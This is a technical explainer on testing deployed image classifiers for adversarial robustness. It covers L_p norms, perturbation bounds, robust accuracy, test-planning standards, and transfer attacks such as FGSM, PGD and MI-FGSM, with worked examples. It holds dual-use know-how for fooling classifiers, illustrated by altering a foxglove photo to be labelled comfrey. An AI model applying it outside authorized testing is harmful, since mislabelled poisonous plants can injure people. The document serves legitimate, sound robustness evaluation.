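# Choosing adversarial attacks and L_p perturbation bounds for robustness tests of deployed image classifiers

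## Adversarial perturbations, norms and robust accuracy

An image classifier is a program that takes a picture and returns a label for what the picture shows. A classifier that labels ordinary photographs very well can still mislabel photographs that somebody has altered on purpose, even when the alteration is too small for a person to notice. Many companies sell access to classifiers over the internet, and an organization that provides or buys such a service may ask a tester to measure how often it mislabels altered pictures. The measured error rate depends heavily on which methods of alteration (attacks) the tester runs and how large an alteration the tester allows. Testers state the allowed size as a number, which is meaningful only when the picture is represented as a list of numbers.

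### Images, classifiers and adversarial examples

A colour image holds three values for each pixel, one for red, one for green and one for blue. In the usual 8-bit format, each value is a whole number from 0 to 255, and dividing by 255 scales it to between 0 and 1. A picture of 224 by 224 pixels, a common input size for classifiers, is then a list $x$ of 224 × 224 × 3 = 150,528 numbers between 0 and 1. A classifier is a function $f$ from such lists to a fixed set of labels. Most classifiers compute a score for every label and return the label with the highest one.

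Let $y$ be the correct label of $x$, and let $x'$ be an altered version of $x$. The perturbation $\delta = x' - x$ is the difference between the two, value by value. The altered image is an adversarial example if someone altered it on purpose, the classifier gets it wrong, and $y$ is still its correct label. The last condition excludes cases such as painting a dog over a cat, where "dog" becomes the correct answer.

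Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) coined the term "adversarial examples" in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*. Given an image and a wrong label, they searched for the shortest perturbation that would make the classifier return that label while keeping every pixel value between 0 and 1. Solving this exactly is hard in general, so they approximated the answer with a standard optimisation routine. For every network and image they tried, they found an altered version that looked almost the same but that the network misclassified. One of the networks, AlexNet, trained on the ImageNet collection of labelled photographs, labelled a series of randomly chosen pictures "ostrich" after they were altered.

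Random noise does far less harm than an adversarial perturbation of the same size. On images of handwritten digits, perturbations with a typical change of about 0.06 per pixel reduced the accuracy of Szegedy and colleagues' networks to zero. Random noise about sixteen times as strong made the digits hardly readable, but the networks still labelled about half of them correctly. The harm comes from the direction of the change, so a buyer learns little about deliberate alteration from a test with random noise. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, credits Battista Biggio and colleagues with an independent discovery in the same year, and traces adversarial examples against spam filters back to 2004.

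*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) uses a linear classifier to explain why such a small change can have such a large effect. The classifier multiplies each of the $n$ input values by a weight and adds up the results. If an attacker raises every value with a positive weight by a small amount $\varepsilon$ and lowers every value with a negative weight by the same amount, all the changes increase the sum. If the weights have average magnitude $m$, the sum grows by $\varepsilon m n$. With $\varepsilon = 1/255$ and $m = 0.01$, the increase is about 0.12 for a 32 by 32 pixel colour image and about 5.9 for a 224 by 224 one, although each value moves by only one step on the 8-bit scale. Random changes raise the sum as often as they lower it, so their average effect is zero.

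Neural networks are not linear, but Goodfellow and colleagues argued that they behave linearly enough for the same trick to work. Their attack, the fast gradient sign method, is one line:

$$\delta = \varepsilon \cdot \operatorname{sign}\big(\nabla_x J(x, y)\big)$$

Here $J$ is the loss, which measures how wrong the classifier is on $x$. The attacker uses its gradient $\nabla_x J$ to determine whether raising or lowering each input value would increase the loss, then changes the image in a single step. On handwritten digits with $\varepsilon = 0.25$, the attack raised the error rate of one type of network from about 1% to 89.4%. Linearity may not fully explain this vulnerability. Mangal, Leino and colleagues (2023) wrote in *Is Certifying $\ell_p$ Robustness Still Worthwhile?* that the causes are still not fully understood.

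### Norms and the bound

A norm measures the size of the whole perturbation $\delta$ as a single number. The relevant tests use four norms, and a small example shows how they differ. Changing an image of only four values from (100, 30, 200, 50)/255 to (108, 26, 200, 51)/255 gives the perturbation $\delta$ = (8, −4, 0, 1)/255.

| Norm | Formula | What it measures | Value here |
|---|---|---|---|
| $L_0$ | number of $i$ with $\delta_i \neq 0$ | how many values changed | 3 |
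| $L_1$ | $\sum_i \lvert\delta_i\rvert$ | total change | (8 + 4 + 0 + 1)/255 = 13/255 ≈ 0.051 |
| $L_2$ | $\sqrt{\sum_i \delta_i^2}$ | Euclidean length | √(64 + 16 + 0 + 1)/255 = 9/255 ≈ 0.035 |
| $L_\infty$ | $\max_i \lvert\delta_i\rvert$ | largest single change | 8/255 ≈ 0.031 |

The name $L_p$ comes from the formula $\left(\sum_i \lvert\delta_i\rvert^p\right)^{1/p}$, which gives the $L_1$ norm when $p = 1$, the $L_2$ norm when $p = 2$, and the $L_\infty$ norm in the limit as $p$ grows. $L_0$ is called a norm by convention, but it is actually a count, and doubling a perturbation does not double it. Which of two perturbations is larger can depend on the norm. For example, the perturbation (13, 0, 0, 0)/255 has the same $L_1$ norm as the one in the table, but a larger $L_\infty$ norm and a smaller $L_0$ norm. A perturbation size such as 0.03 is therefore ambiguous unless the norm is specified.

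The bound, written $\varepsilon$, is the largest norm that a perturbation may have in the test. Together with the norm it fixes, for each original image, the set of altered images that count:

$$\{\, x + \delta \;:\; \lVert\delta\rVert_p \le \varepsilon \ \text{ and every value of } x + \delta \text{ lies between 0 and 1} \,\}$$

The second condition keeps the result a valid image. A value of 250/255 can rise by only five steps, even if the bound permits eight. A tester can also bound two norms at once. *How Much Do $\ell_1$ Attacks Need Concentrated Perturbations?* (Shirian, Vadaei and Hemmat, 2026) limits both the total change and the largest single change.

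Under an $L_\infty$ bound of 8/255, each value of the toy image can take 17 levels (eight up, eight down, or no change), which gives 17⁴ = 83,521 allowed images, few enough for a program to try them all. For a colour image of 32 by 32 pixels, the same bound allows up to 17³⁰⁷² versions, a number with nearly 3,800 digits, which is far too many to try.

Robustness tests also assume that every image in the perturbation set has the same correct label. *RobustBench*, by Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, is a public ranking of classifiers by their resistance to attack. It relies on bounds small enough for this assumption to hold, customarily 8/255 for small images and 4/255 for ImageNet, both in the $L_\infty$ norm. If a bound is large enough for the attacker to turn an image of a cat into one of a dog, some of the predictions counted as errors are actually correct.

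### Robust accuracy

Ordinary accuracy, which researchers call clean accuracy, is the share of unaltered test images that a classifier labels correctly. Robust accuracy is the share that it still labels correctly under attack within the stated bound. In its strict form the definition covers every allowed perturbation. An image counts as correct only if

$$f(x + \delta) = y \quad \text{for all allowed } \delta.$$

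The allowed perturbations include leaving the image unchanged, so images that the classifier gets wrong before any attack also count as errors in robust accuracy, which therefore can never exceed clean accuracy. Attack papers often report the attack success rate, which is easy to confuse with robust accuracy. Shirian and colleagues compute it only over images that the classifier labelled correctly before the attack. If a classifier has a clean accuracy of 80% and an attack succeeds on half of the images it had labelled correctly, the attack success rate is 50% and the robust accuracy is 40%.

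Robustness on an image requires a correct label for every member of the perturbation set, so one successful attack is enough to disprove it. Anyone can check the result by submitting the altered image. A failed attack doesn't prove robustness. The set may contain no adversarial example, or the attack may have missed millions of them because it took steps of the wrong size, stopped too early or followed a misleading gradient. The tester sees a correct label either way. Testing every member of the set is infeasible. Croce and colleagues note that computing exact robust accuracy is NP-hard even for networks with a single layer, which means that no known method does it in reasonable time as problems grow.

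So what a tester measures is the share of images on which the attacks failed, and this includes any images that a better attack would have broken. For the images in the test,

$$\text{measured robust accuracy} \;\ge\; \text{true robust accuracy}.$$

The result of one attack doesn't show how wide this gap is, but running a second attack reveals part of it. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (Reznik, Sipper and colleagues, 2026) lists four ImageNet classifiers trained to resist attack, with two results for each on the same 1,000 images at the same $L_\infty$ bound of 4/255. The first result comes from projected gradient descent, which takes many small steps along the gradient and pulls the image back inside the bound after each one. The second comes from AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks. Swin-L scored 63.9% under the first and 62.3% under the second.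 ResNet-101 scored 46.5% and 42.2%, so 43 of its images had counted as robust only because the first attack was too weak to cause a misclassification.

Croce and colleagues describe a more severe case, in which a model's robust accuracy under AutoAttack fell from 18.5% to 7.4% when they only increased the number of restarts for one of the four attacks from one to thirty. Mangal and colleagues conclude that a measured robust accuracy is specific to the attacks used and the date of the test. NIST describes a long series of published defences that did well against weak attacks but were later broken by stronger ones.

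Certification methods try to prove, for each image, that no allowed perturbation changes the label. The share of images that are correctly labelled and have such a proof is a lower bound on robust accuracy. Croce and colleagues leave these bounds out of their ranking because they are often far below the true value, especially for classifiers not trained with certification in mind.

### What the attacker knows

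A threat model specifies what the attacker wants, knows and is allowed to do. The attacker may want any wrong label or a particular one, such as "ostrich". The attacker is allowed to alter the image within the bound and, in some tests, to send the classifier a limited number of requests. Tests differ most in what the attacker knows.

With white-box access, the attacker has the model's structure and trained parameters, which are enough to compute the gradient and run the fast gradient sign method. With black-box access, the attacker can only send images and read the model's replies. This attacker can't compute the model's gradient directly, and must either prepare altered images on another model, which may not fool the target, or search for them by querying the target repeatedly. NIST places a range of cases between the two, such as an attacker who knows the model's structure but not its parameters.

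True robust accuracy depends on the classifier, the images and the bound, not on the attacker's access to the model. Access affects how close the accuracy measured under an attack can come to the true value, which is why NIST treats full access as the way to test against a worst-case attacker and why RobustBench assumes full access throughout.

A deployed service seldom offers full access to its model. The provider runs the model on its own machines, and the customer submits images and receives predictions, with no information about how the model was trained. *How stealthy is stealthy?* (2025), a study of attacks on such services, calls full access an unrealistic assumption. Vision services often return confidence scores for their top few labels, which help an attacker a good deal, but others return only a label. *Low-Cost Hard-Label Adversarial Attack with Theoretical Foundations* (Liu,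 Zhang and colleagues, 2026) attributes the withholding of scores to privacy rules and the limited resources of mobile devices. A provider that commissions a test of its own service could give the tester the model, but a customer usually doesn't have it.

Classifiers not trained to resist attack remain easy to fool. With full access to the models, Shirian and colleagues fooled standard classifiers on roughly 64% to 97% of the images they had labelled correctly. Using only the predicted labels, Liu and colleagues fooled a standard ImageNet classifier on all 200 test images at an $L_\infty$ bound of 0.05, with at most 3,000 queries per image. Training on adversarial examples helps, but accuracy under attack is still well below accuracy on clean images. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) reports 93.6% clean and 75.28% robust accuracy at 8/255 for the most robust of 98 adversarially trained classifiers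 on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. It also reports averages of 73.12% clean and 46.69% robust accuracy at 4/255 for 30 ImageNet classifiers.

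## How the tester and the requester agree on a test plan

Most robust accuracies in the research literature come from researchers who chose the attacks and the bound themselves. In tests of commercial services, the people making those choices often have a financial stake in the result. IEEE Std 3129-2023 (IEEE, 2023) sets out a procedure for testing the robustness of image recognition services that customers reach through an application programming interface (API). The standard is active and voluntary, and its working group has no revision under way. OECD's *IEEE 3129-2023*, an entry in a public catalogue of tools for trustworthy AI, lists no examples of its use, but organizations are not required to submit them.

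### Roles and permission

The standard defines three roles. The requester asks for the test, the tester carries it out, and the service provider offers the service under test. The provider may request a test to check or improve the service, usually before release and sometimes at intervals afterwards. A user may request one once the service is on the market, to decide whether to buy it or how far to rely on it. The tester may be an independent laboratory, a user with enough expertise, or the provider, so one company can fill all three roles.

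IEEE distinguishes self-evaluation, in which providers test their own services, from third-party evaluation, in which a laboratory tests them, "generally upon the request and under the permission from the service provider". Under the definition of the requester, a customer may also request a test, but the laboratory would generally still need the provider's request and permission. The word "generally" allows other arrangements, but the standard has no procedure for a provider who refuses. A customer who runs the attacks without a laboratory fits neither category well.

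The tester must get the service's label set from the provider and use it to label the test images. If the tester labels a photograph "foxglove" and the service returns only *Digitalis purpurea*, a tester who compares the labels carelessly will count a correct answer as an error.

### What the parties settle in the planning phase

Before the test, the requester and the tester normally make an agreement about the work, and IEEE leaves that agreement, with its commercial terms, outside the standard's scope. The evaluation itself starts with a plan. The tester then measures how the service copes with ordinary corruptions such as blur, fog and compression, runs the adversarial attacks and writes a report. In the planning phase the tester and the requester "shall" determine:

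- the target service and whatever the tester needs to reach it, such as accounts and credentials;
- the corruptions and adversarial attacks;
- the source of the images;
- parameters that depend on the type of service, such as how closely an object detector's box must match the true one;
- parameters of each corruption or attack, for example the severity of a corruption or the $L_p$ bound.

In the standard, "shall" marks a requirement and "should" a recommendation. The clause on adversarial tests uses "shall" for agreeing on the attacks and setting a maximum number of queries, but only "should" for fixing the bound in advance. The standard is stricter about less consequential settings, such as the severity of each corruption, which the parties "shall" negotiate. The planning clause requires the parameters of each attack to be settled, but it mentions the bound only as an example. A tester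 who picked the bound after seeing some results could still claim, with some justification, that the test conformed. Parties who want to prevent this have to require in their own plan that the bound be fixed in advance.

The standard also does not give a value for the bound, specify a norm or provide a method for choosing either. Its worked example of an evaluation lists an image classification service as the target, ImageNet as the source of images and 24 attacks, but it has no entry for a bound or a maximum number of queries. A test plan copied from this example would therefore not limit how much an attack may change an image.

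The parties must also agree on what counts as a correct answer when the service returns several labels with confidence scores, because the same attack and bound can produce quite different robust accuracies under different rules. Suppose the service labels an altered photograph of a foxglove "comfrey" with 52% confidence and "foxglove" with 43%. The attack succeeds if only the top label counts, but fails if the parties accept the right label anywhere in the top two. A third option in the standard is to accept only labels above a confidence threshold. With a threshold of 60%, neither label qualifies and the answer counts as wrong.

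IEEE recommends at least 10,000 test images, which the tester may take from public collections, the web, their own stock or the requester. With 10,000 randomly drawn images, the 95% margin of error for a measured rate near 50% is about one percentage point. With 1,000 it is about three points, and with 200 about seven. These margins cover only sampling error, not adversarial examples that the attacks missed, and they mean little if the test images differ from those that customers send.

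### What the report must contain

A requester who doubts a result, or wants to check it a year later, needs to be able to run the test again. The standard requires the report to contain at least:

- the target service;
- information about the tester;
- a description of each test, with the image source, the attack or corruption, and the steps taken;
- the metrics;
- the settings that depend on the type of service;
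- the settings of each corruption or attack;
- the results.

The perturbation bound is one of the settings of each attack, so a conforming report has to disclose it even if the tester chose it late. IEEE also expects the tester to give the requester any other information needed to repeat the evaluation, but does not specify what that information is.

To repeat the test, the requester needs the version of the attack software, the number of steps and restarts, and the random seeds, since many attacks begin from a random starting point. If an attack was prepared on another model, the requester needs that model too. It also helps to keep the altered images, because anyone can resubmit them to see whether the service still misclassifies them. The provider may have replaced the classifier in the meantime, so unless the report records the version and the dates, nobody can tell whether a different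 result means that the service changed or that the test was faulty.

### What each party gains and knows

A provider who wants to show the report to customers benefits from a high robust accuracy, and can raise the figure without improving the classifier. One way is to choose weak attacks, which miss adversarial examples that stronger ones would find. Another is to choose a small bound. Every image allowed at 2/255 is also allowed at 8/255 in the same norm, so lowering the bound can only raise true robust accuracy or leave it unchanged, and at a bound of zero it equals clean accuracy. If the headline figure is an average over attacks, the provider can also raise it by adding weak attacks to the list. For example, if a classifier scores 40% under each of two strong attacks and 75% under each of three weak ones, including the weak attacks raises its average from 40% to 61%.

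The same provider may want the opposite from a private test before release, when a weakness found in the laboratory does less harm than one found by an attacker. A buyer reading a provider's report should therefore ask why the provider commissioned it and whether other tests came before it. If the provider ran several test plans and published only the most flattering results, the report can mislead even if everything in it is accurate.

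Buyers can also have a stake in the result. One who wants a lower price or a way out of a contract gains from a harsh test, and a bound large enough to turn every photograph plain grey will defeat any classifier. More often, the buyer lacks expertise. A park authority or a garden retailer can't easily judge whether twenty steps of an attack are enough, or whether 4/255 is generous. An independent laboratory can, but it depends on the requester for its fee and perhaps for its next job, and weak attacks are cheaper to run and produce results that providers like.

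Providers were well represented in the working group that wrote the standard. Six of its twelve member organizations were companies, including Alibaba, Cloudwalk and Microsoft, which sell image recognition. The rest were universities and research institutes, and no customers' association took part. Buyers therefore shouldn't assume that the standard protects their interests by default, though the group's membership is not evidence that anyone weakened the text. A single bound for faces, plants and road signs would have been hard to defend in any case.

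Each party also has information that the others need. The provider knows the label set, how the service resizes and compresses pictures, whether it returns scores, when the model last changed and whether the service blocks accounts that send suspicious sequences of requests. The buyer knows what the real photographs look like, who might want to fool the service and what harm a wrong answer can do. For example, confusing two harmless grasses may not matter to anyone, but mistaking foxglove for comfrey can poison someone. The tester knows which attacks work, what resources they need and which perturbation bounds other testers have used. A plan written by only the tester and the provider tends to leave out the buyer's knowledge, even though the buyer is the one who relies on the answers.

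The buyer also depends on the provider for permission to test. A single attack that queries the service repeatedly can send 30 million requests if it uses 10,000 images and up to 3,000 requests for each. At one dollar per thousand requests, that would cost $30,000, and the traffic may look like an assault on the service and breach its terms of use. The buyer has the most leverage before signing the purchase contract, when the provider still has a reason to consent to a test and waive the fees.

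### How other kinds of testing settle the same questions

ISO/IEC 17025, the international standard for testing and calibration laboratories, covers what a laboratory must do before accepting a job. According to *7.1 Review of Requests, Tenders, and Contracts*, the laboratory needs a procedure to ensure that the requirements are clear and documented, that it has the capability and resources to meet them, and that its methods suit the customer's needs. ANSI's *The Importance of Contract Review* notes that laboratories often receive too little information to do the test, and says the laboratory is responsible for correcting this. The laboratory must also warn a customer who asks for an inappropriate method, according to ANSI's *ISO/IEC 17025:2017 Process Requirements*.

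PJLabs (2022), an accreditation body, quotes two further rules. The parties must resolve any differences between the request and the contract before the laboratory starts work. The customer may ask for deviations, but these must not affect the integrity of the laboratory or the validity of the results. For image classifiers, these rules give a laboratory a stronger basis for rejecting a weak attack than a small bound. If a provider insists on a single-step attack and wants to call the result robustness, the laboratory has grounds to object, because the method doesn't measure what the report would claim. A test with a bound of 1/255 is narrow but valid as long as the report states the bound, and the requester decides whether it is worth running.

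ISO/IEC 17025 also requires a laboratory to define its decision rule clearly when a customer wants a pass or fail verdict (Motiva Training, *Background and Principles Presentation*). Under one such rule, which PJLabs describes, an item passes only if the result and its whole margin of uncertainty at 95% confidence lie within the limits. If a contract requires a measured robust accuracy of at least 50% on 10,000 images, a result of 50.6% fails because its margin extends down to 49.6%, while 51.5% passes. Without an agreed rule, the provider would count 50.6% as a pass and the buyer would dispute it. IEEE's standard has no normative references, so a tester can follow it without following ISO/IEC 17025, and the requester has to ask for both.

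Biometric systems face a closely related problem when somebody presents a fake fingerprint to a sensor. ISO/IEC's *Information technology — Biometric presentation attack detection* (30107-3, 2023) covers tests of the mechanisms that detect such fakes. It starts from the premise that a representative set of attacks may be impossible to find. Thickness, moisture, temperature and the mixture of materials can change how a fake fingerprint performs, so a tester can easily define tens of thousands of types. Error rates from one set of fakes don't apply to another, and a more skilled tester may get different rates even with the same type.

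Testers under 30107-3 therefore rate each type of fake separately. ISO/IEC illustrate why with an example of two systems and ten types of fake. The first system detects every fake of nine types and none of the tenth, so it detects 90% overall. The second detects 85% of every type. The first has the better average but is less secure, because an attacker who discovers the tenth type gets past it every time. It is the better system only if something prevents attackers from using that type. One of the standard's measures is the error rate for the most successful type within a given attack potential, which is a rating of the attacker's knowledge, proficiency, resources and motivation. If all ten types fall within that rating, the first system has an error rate of 100% on this measure and the second has 15%.

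The parties planning a test of an image classifier can use both ideas, requiring a separate result for every attack and describing the attacker's resources before choosing attacks to match. The image tester has some advantages over the fingerprint tester, since a bound defines exactly which alterations count and a program can repeat an attack step for step. But the list of possible attacks is as open-ended for images as it is for fingerprints.

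*Technical Guide to Information Security Testing and Assessment* (Scarfone, Souppaya and colleagues, 2008) recommends that penetration testers, who break into computer systems with the owner's consent, work from a written plan. The plan covers the scope of the test, who may conduct it, logistics, the handling of sensitive data and the response to an incident. It also names the systems that the testers may and may not touch, and lists prohibited activities. If a third party hosts some of the systems, it usually has to consent in writing too, which matters for image services because many providers rent their machines from a cloud company. If the test involves activities that the organization's policies normally forbid, the testers need a document called the rules of engagement to authorize those activities. The test team's leader and the organization's senior management sign this document,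 and the testers may depart from it only with specific permission, normally in writing.

Scarfone and colleagues also warn that administrators sometimes tighten their settings just before a test and loosen them afterwards. An image recognition provider could similarly send requests from the test account to a more robust model or block them sooner than usual. Scarfone and colleagues recommend unannounced tests for networks. For an image service, the provider can consent to a test at an unannounced time within a three-month window, and the tester can send some of the images from an ordinary customer account and compare the answers the two accounts receive.

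The Penetration Testing Execution Standard's *Pre-engagement Interactions* separates the meeting about what to test from the discussions of costs and rules of engagement, and notes that that meeting often takes place after the contract is signed. For image classifiers, this order carries a risk, because a laboratory that has already accepted a fixed fee saves money by leaving out attacks and sending fewer queries. The requester does better to settle the attacks and the number of queries before the price.

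### The EU AI Act and the European standards

European law gives some providers a reason to test even if no customer asks them to. Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to achieve an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. This includes measures, where appropriate, to prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control for attacks that use adversarial examples, which the article lists among AI-specific vulnerabilities. The article does not specify an L_p norm, a perturbation bound, which attacks to run or a minimum robust accuracy.

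These duties were due to apply from August 2026, but the EU postponed them with an amending regulation, the AI Omnibus, which entered into force on 27 July 2026. According to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026), the delay covers most of the obligations for high-risk systems in Chapter III of the Act, which contains Article 15. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems in fields such as biometrics, employment and education, and 2 August 2028 for high-risk systems inside products already covered by EU safety law. A face recognition service may well belong to the first group. An ordinary plant-recognition service belongs to neither, so its provider tests at customers' request or for its own information.

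Harmonised standards could supply the detail that Article 15 lacks. Once the EU has published a standard's reference in the Official Journal, a provider who complies with the standard is legally presumed to meet the requirements it covers. The draft on accuracy and robustness is prEN 18229-2. The Institute for Standardization of Serbia's *prSRPS EN 18229-2:2025* (2025), an identical national version, describes high-level requirements that apply across sectors. Comments on it closed on 6 January 2026, and it was still a draft in June. The European standards bodies had aimed to deliver the Act's standards by the last quarter of 2026, according to a summary of their announcement in Longterm Wiki's *prEN 18286 (QMS) enters public enquiry*. Requirements meant for every kind of AI system are unlikely to include a pixel bound for photographs, but they may well oblige providers to justify the bound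 they use.

The ISO/IEC 24029 series specifically addresses the robustness of neural networks. Part 1 is an overview. According to CEN/CENELEC's *Artificial intelligence (AI)*, Part 2 covers how to select, apply and manage formal methods, which are proof techniques like those behind certification. That scope includes neither a list of attacks nor a value for the perturbation bound. Somebody has to choose the bound before robustness can be proved, because a proof holds only for a stated bound. Such proofs also generally require the model itself, which a buyer with only API access doesn't have. For now, the tester and the requester have to choose the attacks and the bound themselves.

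### An example plan for a plant-recognition service

Suppose a national park authority wants to add a plant-recognition service to its visitor app, which warns people about poisonous plants. Visitors can see each other's photographs and the labels on them, so a prankster could upload a photograph of a foxglove altered to make the service label it as comfrey. The authority asks an independent laboratory to test a service already on the market, and the provider consents. The plan below combines the items that IEEE requires with the laboratory's duties under ISO/IEC 17025 and the permissions that Scarfone and colleagues recommend. Its numbers are illustrative.

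The test plan includes both kinds of black-box attack. Transfer attacks use a substitute model that the laboratory has full access to, and query attacks use the service's responses. Two query attacks, each limited to 3,000 requests per image, can send up to 60 million requests for 10,000 images, which takes about three and a half days at 200 requests per second.

| Item to settle | Example entry | Who supplies it |
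|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Decide whether to buy the service | Authority |
| Target | Named version of the API; the provider reports any change of model during the test | Provider |
| Permission | Written consent, also from the cloud host if its terms require it; test accounts; up to 61 million requests at no more than 200 per second; any seven days within a three-month window | Provider |
| Attacker | Wants any wrong label for a poisonous plant; can't see the model; sees the top five labels with scores | Authority describes the threat; laboratory states it in technical terms |
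| Label set | All species names that the service can return, with synonyms | Provider |
| Correct answer | The top label is the right species | Authority |
| Images | 10,000 photographs of poisonous plants, mostly from the park, with labels checked by a botanist; the provider doesn't see them beforehand | Authority and laboratory |
| Image handling | Resizing and compression inside the service; the bound applies to the picture as the laboratory sends it | Provider; laboratory |
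| Corruptions | Fog, motion blur, compression and partial masking, at three severities each | Authority and laboratory |
| Attacks | Two transfer attacks on three substitute models; two query attacks, one using scores and one using only labels; steps and restarts listed for each | Laboratory proposes; authority agrees |
| Norm and bound | $L_\infty$, 4/255, fixed in writing before the first attack | Laboratory proposes and explains; authority agrees |
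| Query limit | 3,000 requests per image for each query attack | Laboratory proposes; provider confirms capacity |
| Account blocking | Switched off for the main test; a smaller run with it on | Provider discloses; authority decides |
| Results and decision rule | A result for each attack, and the share of images that withstand all of them; pass only if the whole 95% margin for that share lies above 50% | Authority, with the laboratory's advice |
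| Incidents and changes | Stop if the service slows for other customers; changes to the plan only in writing | All three |
| Data | Laboratory stores the photographs encrypted and deletes them after a year | Authority |
| Report | IEEE's seven items, plus altered images, substitute models, software versions, random seeds and a dated log of requests | Laboratory |
| Signatures | Before the first attack | All three |

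## Transfer attacks made on a substitute model

In a transfer attack, the laboratory testing the plant-recognition service alters images until a substitute model misclassifies them, then submits them to the service and counts the errors. Each altered image requires one request. In the example plan, two transfer attacks on three substitutes produce 60,000 altered images. Sending these and the 10,000 originals takes about six minutes at 200 requests per second. The two query attacks take three and a half days.

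### Why an image that fools one model often fools another

Szegedy and colleagues found that altered digits often fooled networks other than the one used to make them, even networks trained on different images. Goodfellow and colleagues attributed this to perturbations lining up with a model's weights, which tend to be similar across models that learn the same task. If so, the gradients of different models should point in similar directions. However, Liu, Chen and colleagues (*Delving into Transferable Adversarial Examples and Black-box Attacks*, 2016) compared five ImageNet classifiers and found their gradients almost at right angles to each other.

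The five classifiers' boundaries between right and wrong answers, however, lay close together. Liu and colleagues altered a photograph of an anemone fish along the gradient of one classifier, VGG-16, and along a random direction at right angles to that gradient. They then plotted how far the image could move before each classifier's label became wrong. The boundaries were nearer to the original image along VGG-16's gradient than along the random direction. In this plot, an image pushed well past VGG-16's boundary had crossed the others too.

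Two gradients can be nearly perpendicular and still be much more aligned than random directions, because an image has so many dimensions. In a space of 150,528 dimensions, two random directions typically have a cosine of about 0.003, so a cosine of 0.03 between two gradients would be about ten times what chance predicts.

The plot also suggests why small perturbations often fail to transfer. VGG-16 had a small region of wrong answers close to the original image and the other classifiers didn't, so a perturbation that ends there fools only VGG-16. One photograph can't establish a general rule, and Liu and colleagues call the explanation partial. But Wang, Feng and colleagues (2020) note in *Perception Improvement for Free* that attacks on hidden models generally need larger perturbations than attacks on known ones.

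Targeted attacks, which aim for a specific wrong label, transfer less easily than untargeted ones, because models differ less in where the correct label's region ends than in which wrong label lies beyond it. When Liu and colleagues made targeted images on one classifier, the other four returned the target label for at most 4% of them. The other classifiers misclassified 61% to 95% of untargeted images with about the same distortion.

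### The algorithms and where the bound enters

The attacks in this family all use the gradient of the substitute's loss $J$. For the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), that means the same single step of size $\varepsilon$ as before:

$$x' = \operatorname{clip}_{[0,1]}\big(x + \varepsilon \cdot \operatorname{sign}(\nabla_x J(x, y))\big)$$

Clipping keeps every value between 0 and 1. The table shows one step with $\varepsilon = 8/255$ for three pixel values on the 8-bit scale.

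| | Value 1 | Value 2 | Value 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 100 | 250 | 3 |
| Gradient of the loss | 0.4 | 0.001 | −0.02 |
| Sign of the gradient | +1 | +1 | −1 |
| After a step of 8 | 108 | 258 | −5 |
| After clipping | 108 | 255 | 0 |

The perturbation is (8, 5, −3)/255. The first two values receive the same step, although one gradient is 400 times the other, because an $L_\infty$ bound limits each value separately and the attack changes every value by the full limit. Under an $L_2$ bound, the tester replaces the gradient's sign with the gradient divided by its Euclidean length, so values with larger gradients change more.

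The iterated form, called the basic iterative method (BIM) or I-FGSM, takes $T$ smaller steps and recomputes the gradient before each one:

$$x_{t+1} = \operatorname{clip}_{[0,1]}\big(x_t + \alpha \cdot \operatorname{sign}(\nabla_x J(x_t, y))\big), \qquad x_0 = x, \quad \alpha = \varepsilon / T$$

Here the step size $\alpha$ enforces the bound. Ten steps of $\varepsilon/10$ can't add up to more than $\varepsilon$, so the image stays within the bound without further correction.

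Projected gradient descent (PGD) can use larger steps, because it brings the image back inside the bound after each one:

$$x_{t+1} = \Pi_\varepsilon\big(x_t + \alpha \cdot \operatorname{sign}(\nabla_x J(x_t, y))\big)$$

Under an $L_\infty$ bound, the projection $\Pi_\varepsilon$ moves any value that is more than $\varepsilon$ from the original back to a distance of $\varepsilon$, and also clips values to the range from 0 to 1. Suppose that after several steps the three values above are (107, 252, 1), $\alpha$ is 2/255 and the signs are now (+1, −1, −1). The step gives (109, 250, −1), which the projection changes to (108, 250, 0) because the first value is outside the $L_\infty$ bound and the third is below the pixel range. Under an $L_2$ bound, the projection shortens the whole perturbation to length $\varepsilon$ if it is longer than that.

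Dong, Fu and colleagues (2019), in *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness*, describe PGD as similar to BIM but with random starting points. But Mao, Fu and colleagues (2022), in *Transfer Attacks Revisited*, removed the random start from their PGD to compare it directly with FGSM. A test plan that lists only "PGD" therefore doesn't specify the starting point or the number and size of the steps.

The momentum variant, MI-FGSM, keeps a running total $g$ of past gradients and steps in the direction of that total:

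$$g_{t+1} = \mu \, g_t + \frac{\nabla_x J(x_t, y)}{\lVert \nabla_x J(x_t, y) \rVert_1}, \qquad x_{t+1} = \Pi_\varepsilon\big(x_t + \alpha \cdot \operatorname{sign}(g_{t+1})\big)$$

Dividing by the $L_1$ norm gives every gradient the same weight when it is added to the total, and the decay factor $\mu$ sets how quickly older gradients fade. Suppose $\mu = 1$ and the first two scaled gradients are (0.5, 0.3, −0.2) and (−0.1, 0.6, −0.3). Their total is (0.4, 0.9, −0.5), so the first input value keeps rising at the second step, whereas without momentum it would fall. The total smooths out changes of direction that are specific to the substitute. The attack applies the bound exactly as PGD does.

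For a targeted attack, the tester replaces $y$ with the target label and subtracts the step instead of adding it, which lowers the loss for that label.

The service receives an image file, so the tester has to round the adversarial image to whole 8-bit values. If $\varepsilon$ is a whole multiple of 1/255, such as 8/255, rounding can't push a value outside the bound. Rounding can undo part of the attack, so the tester should check that the rounded image still works against the substitute. Saving the image as a JPEG can change the values again and push them outside the bound, which a lossless format avoids.

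### How well each attack transfers

More steps make an attack stronger on the substitute but can make it transfer worse. *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification* (Wang, Ge and colleagues, 2026) compared over a hundred transfer attacks on 1,000 ImageNet-style images under an $L_\infty$ bound of 16/255, which is larger than usual for tests with full access to the model. The untargeted attacks took ten steps, apart from single-step ones such as FGSM. The table gives the percentage of altered images that each network misclassified when the attack used ResNet-50 as its substitute. ViT and Swin are transformers, a different design from the convolutional networks in the first three columns.

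| Attack | ResNet-50 itself | VGG-16 | Inception-v3 | ViT | Swin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 49.2 | 54.6 | 32.8 | 11.9 | 19.4 |
| I-FGSM | 99.6 | 36.5 | 17.7 | 7.5 | 15.7 |
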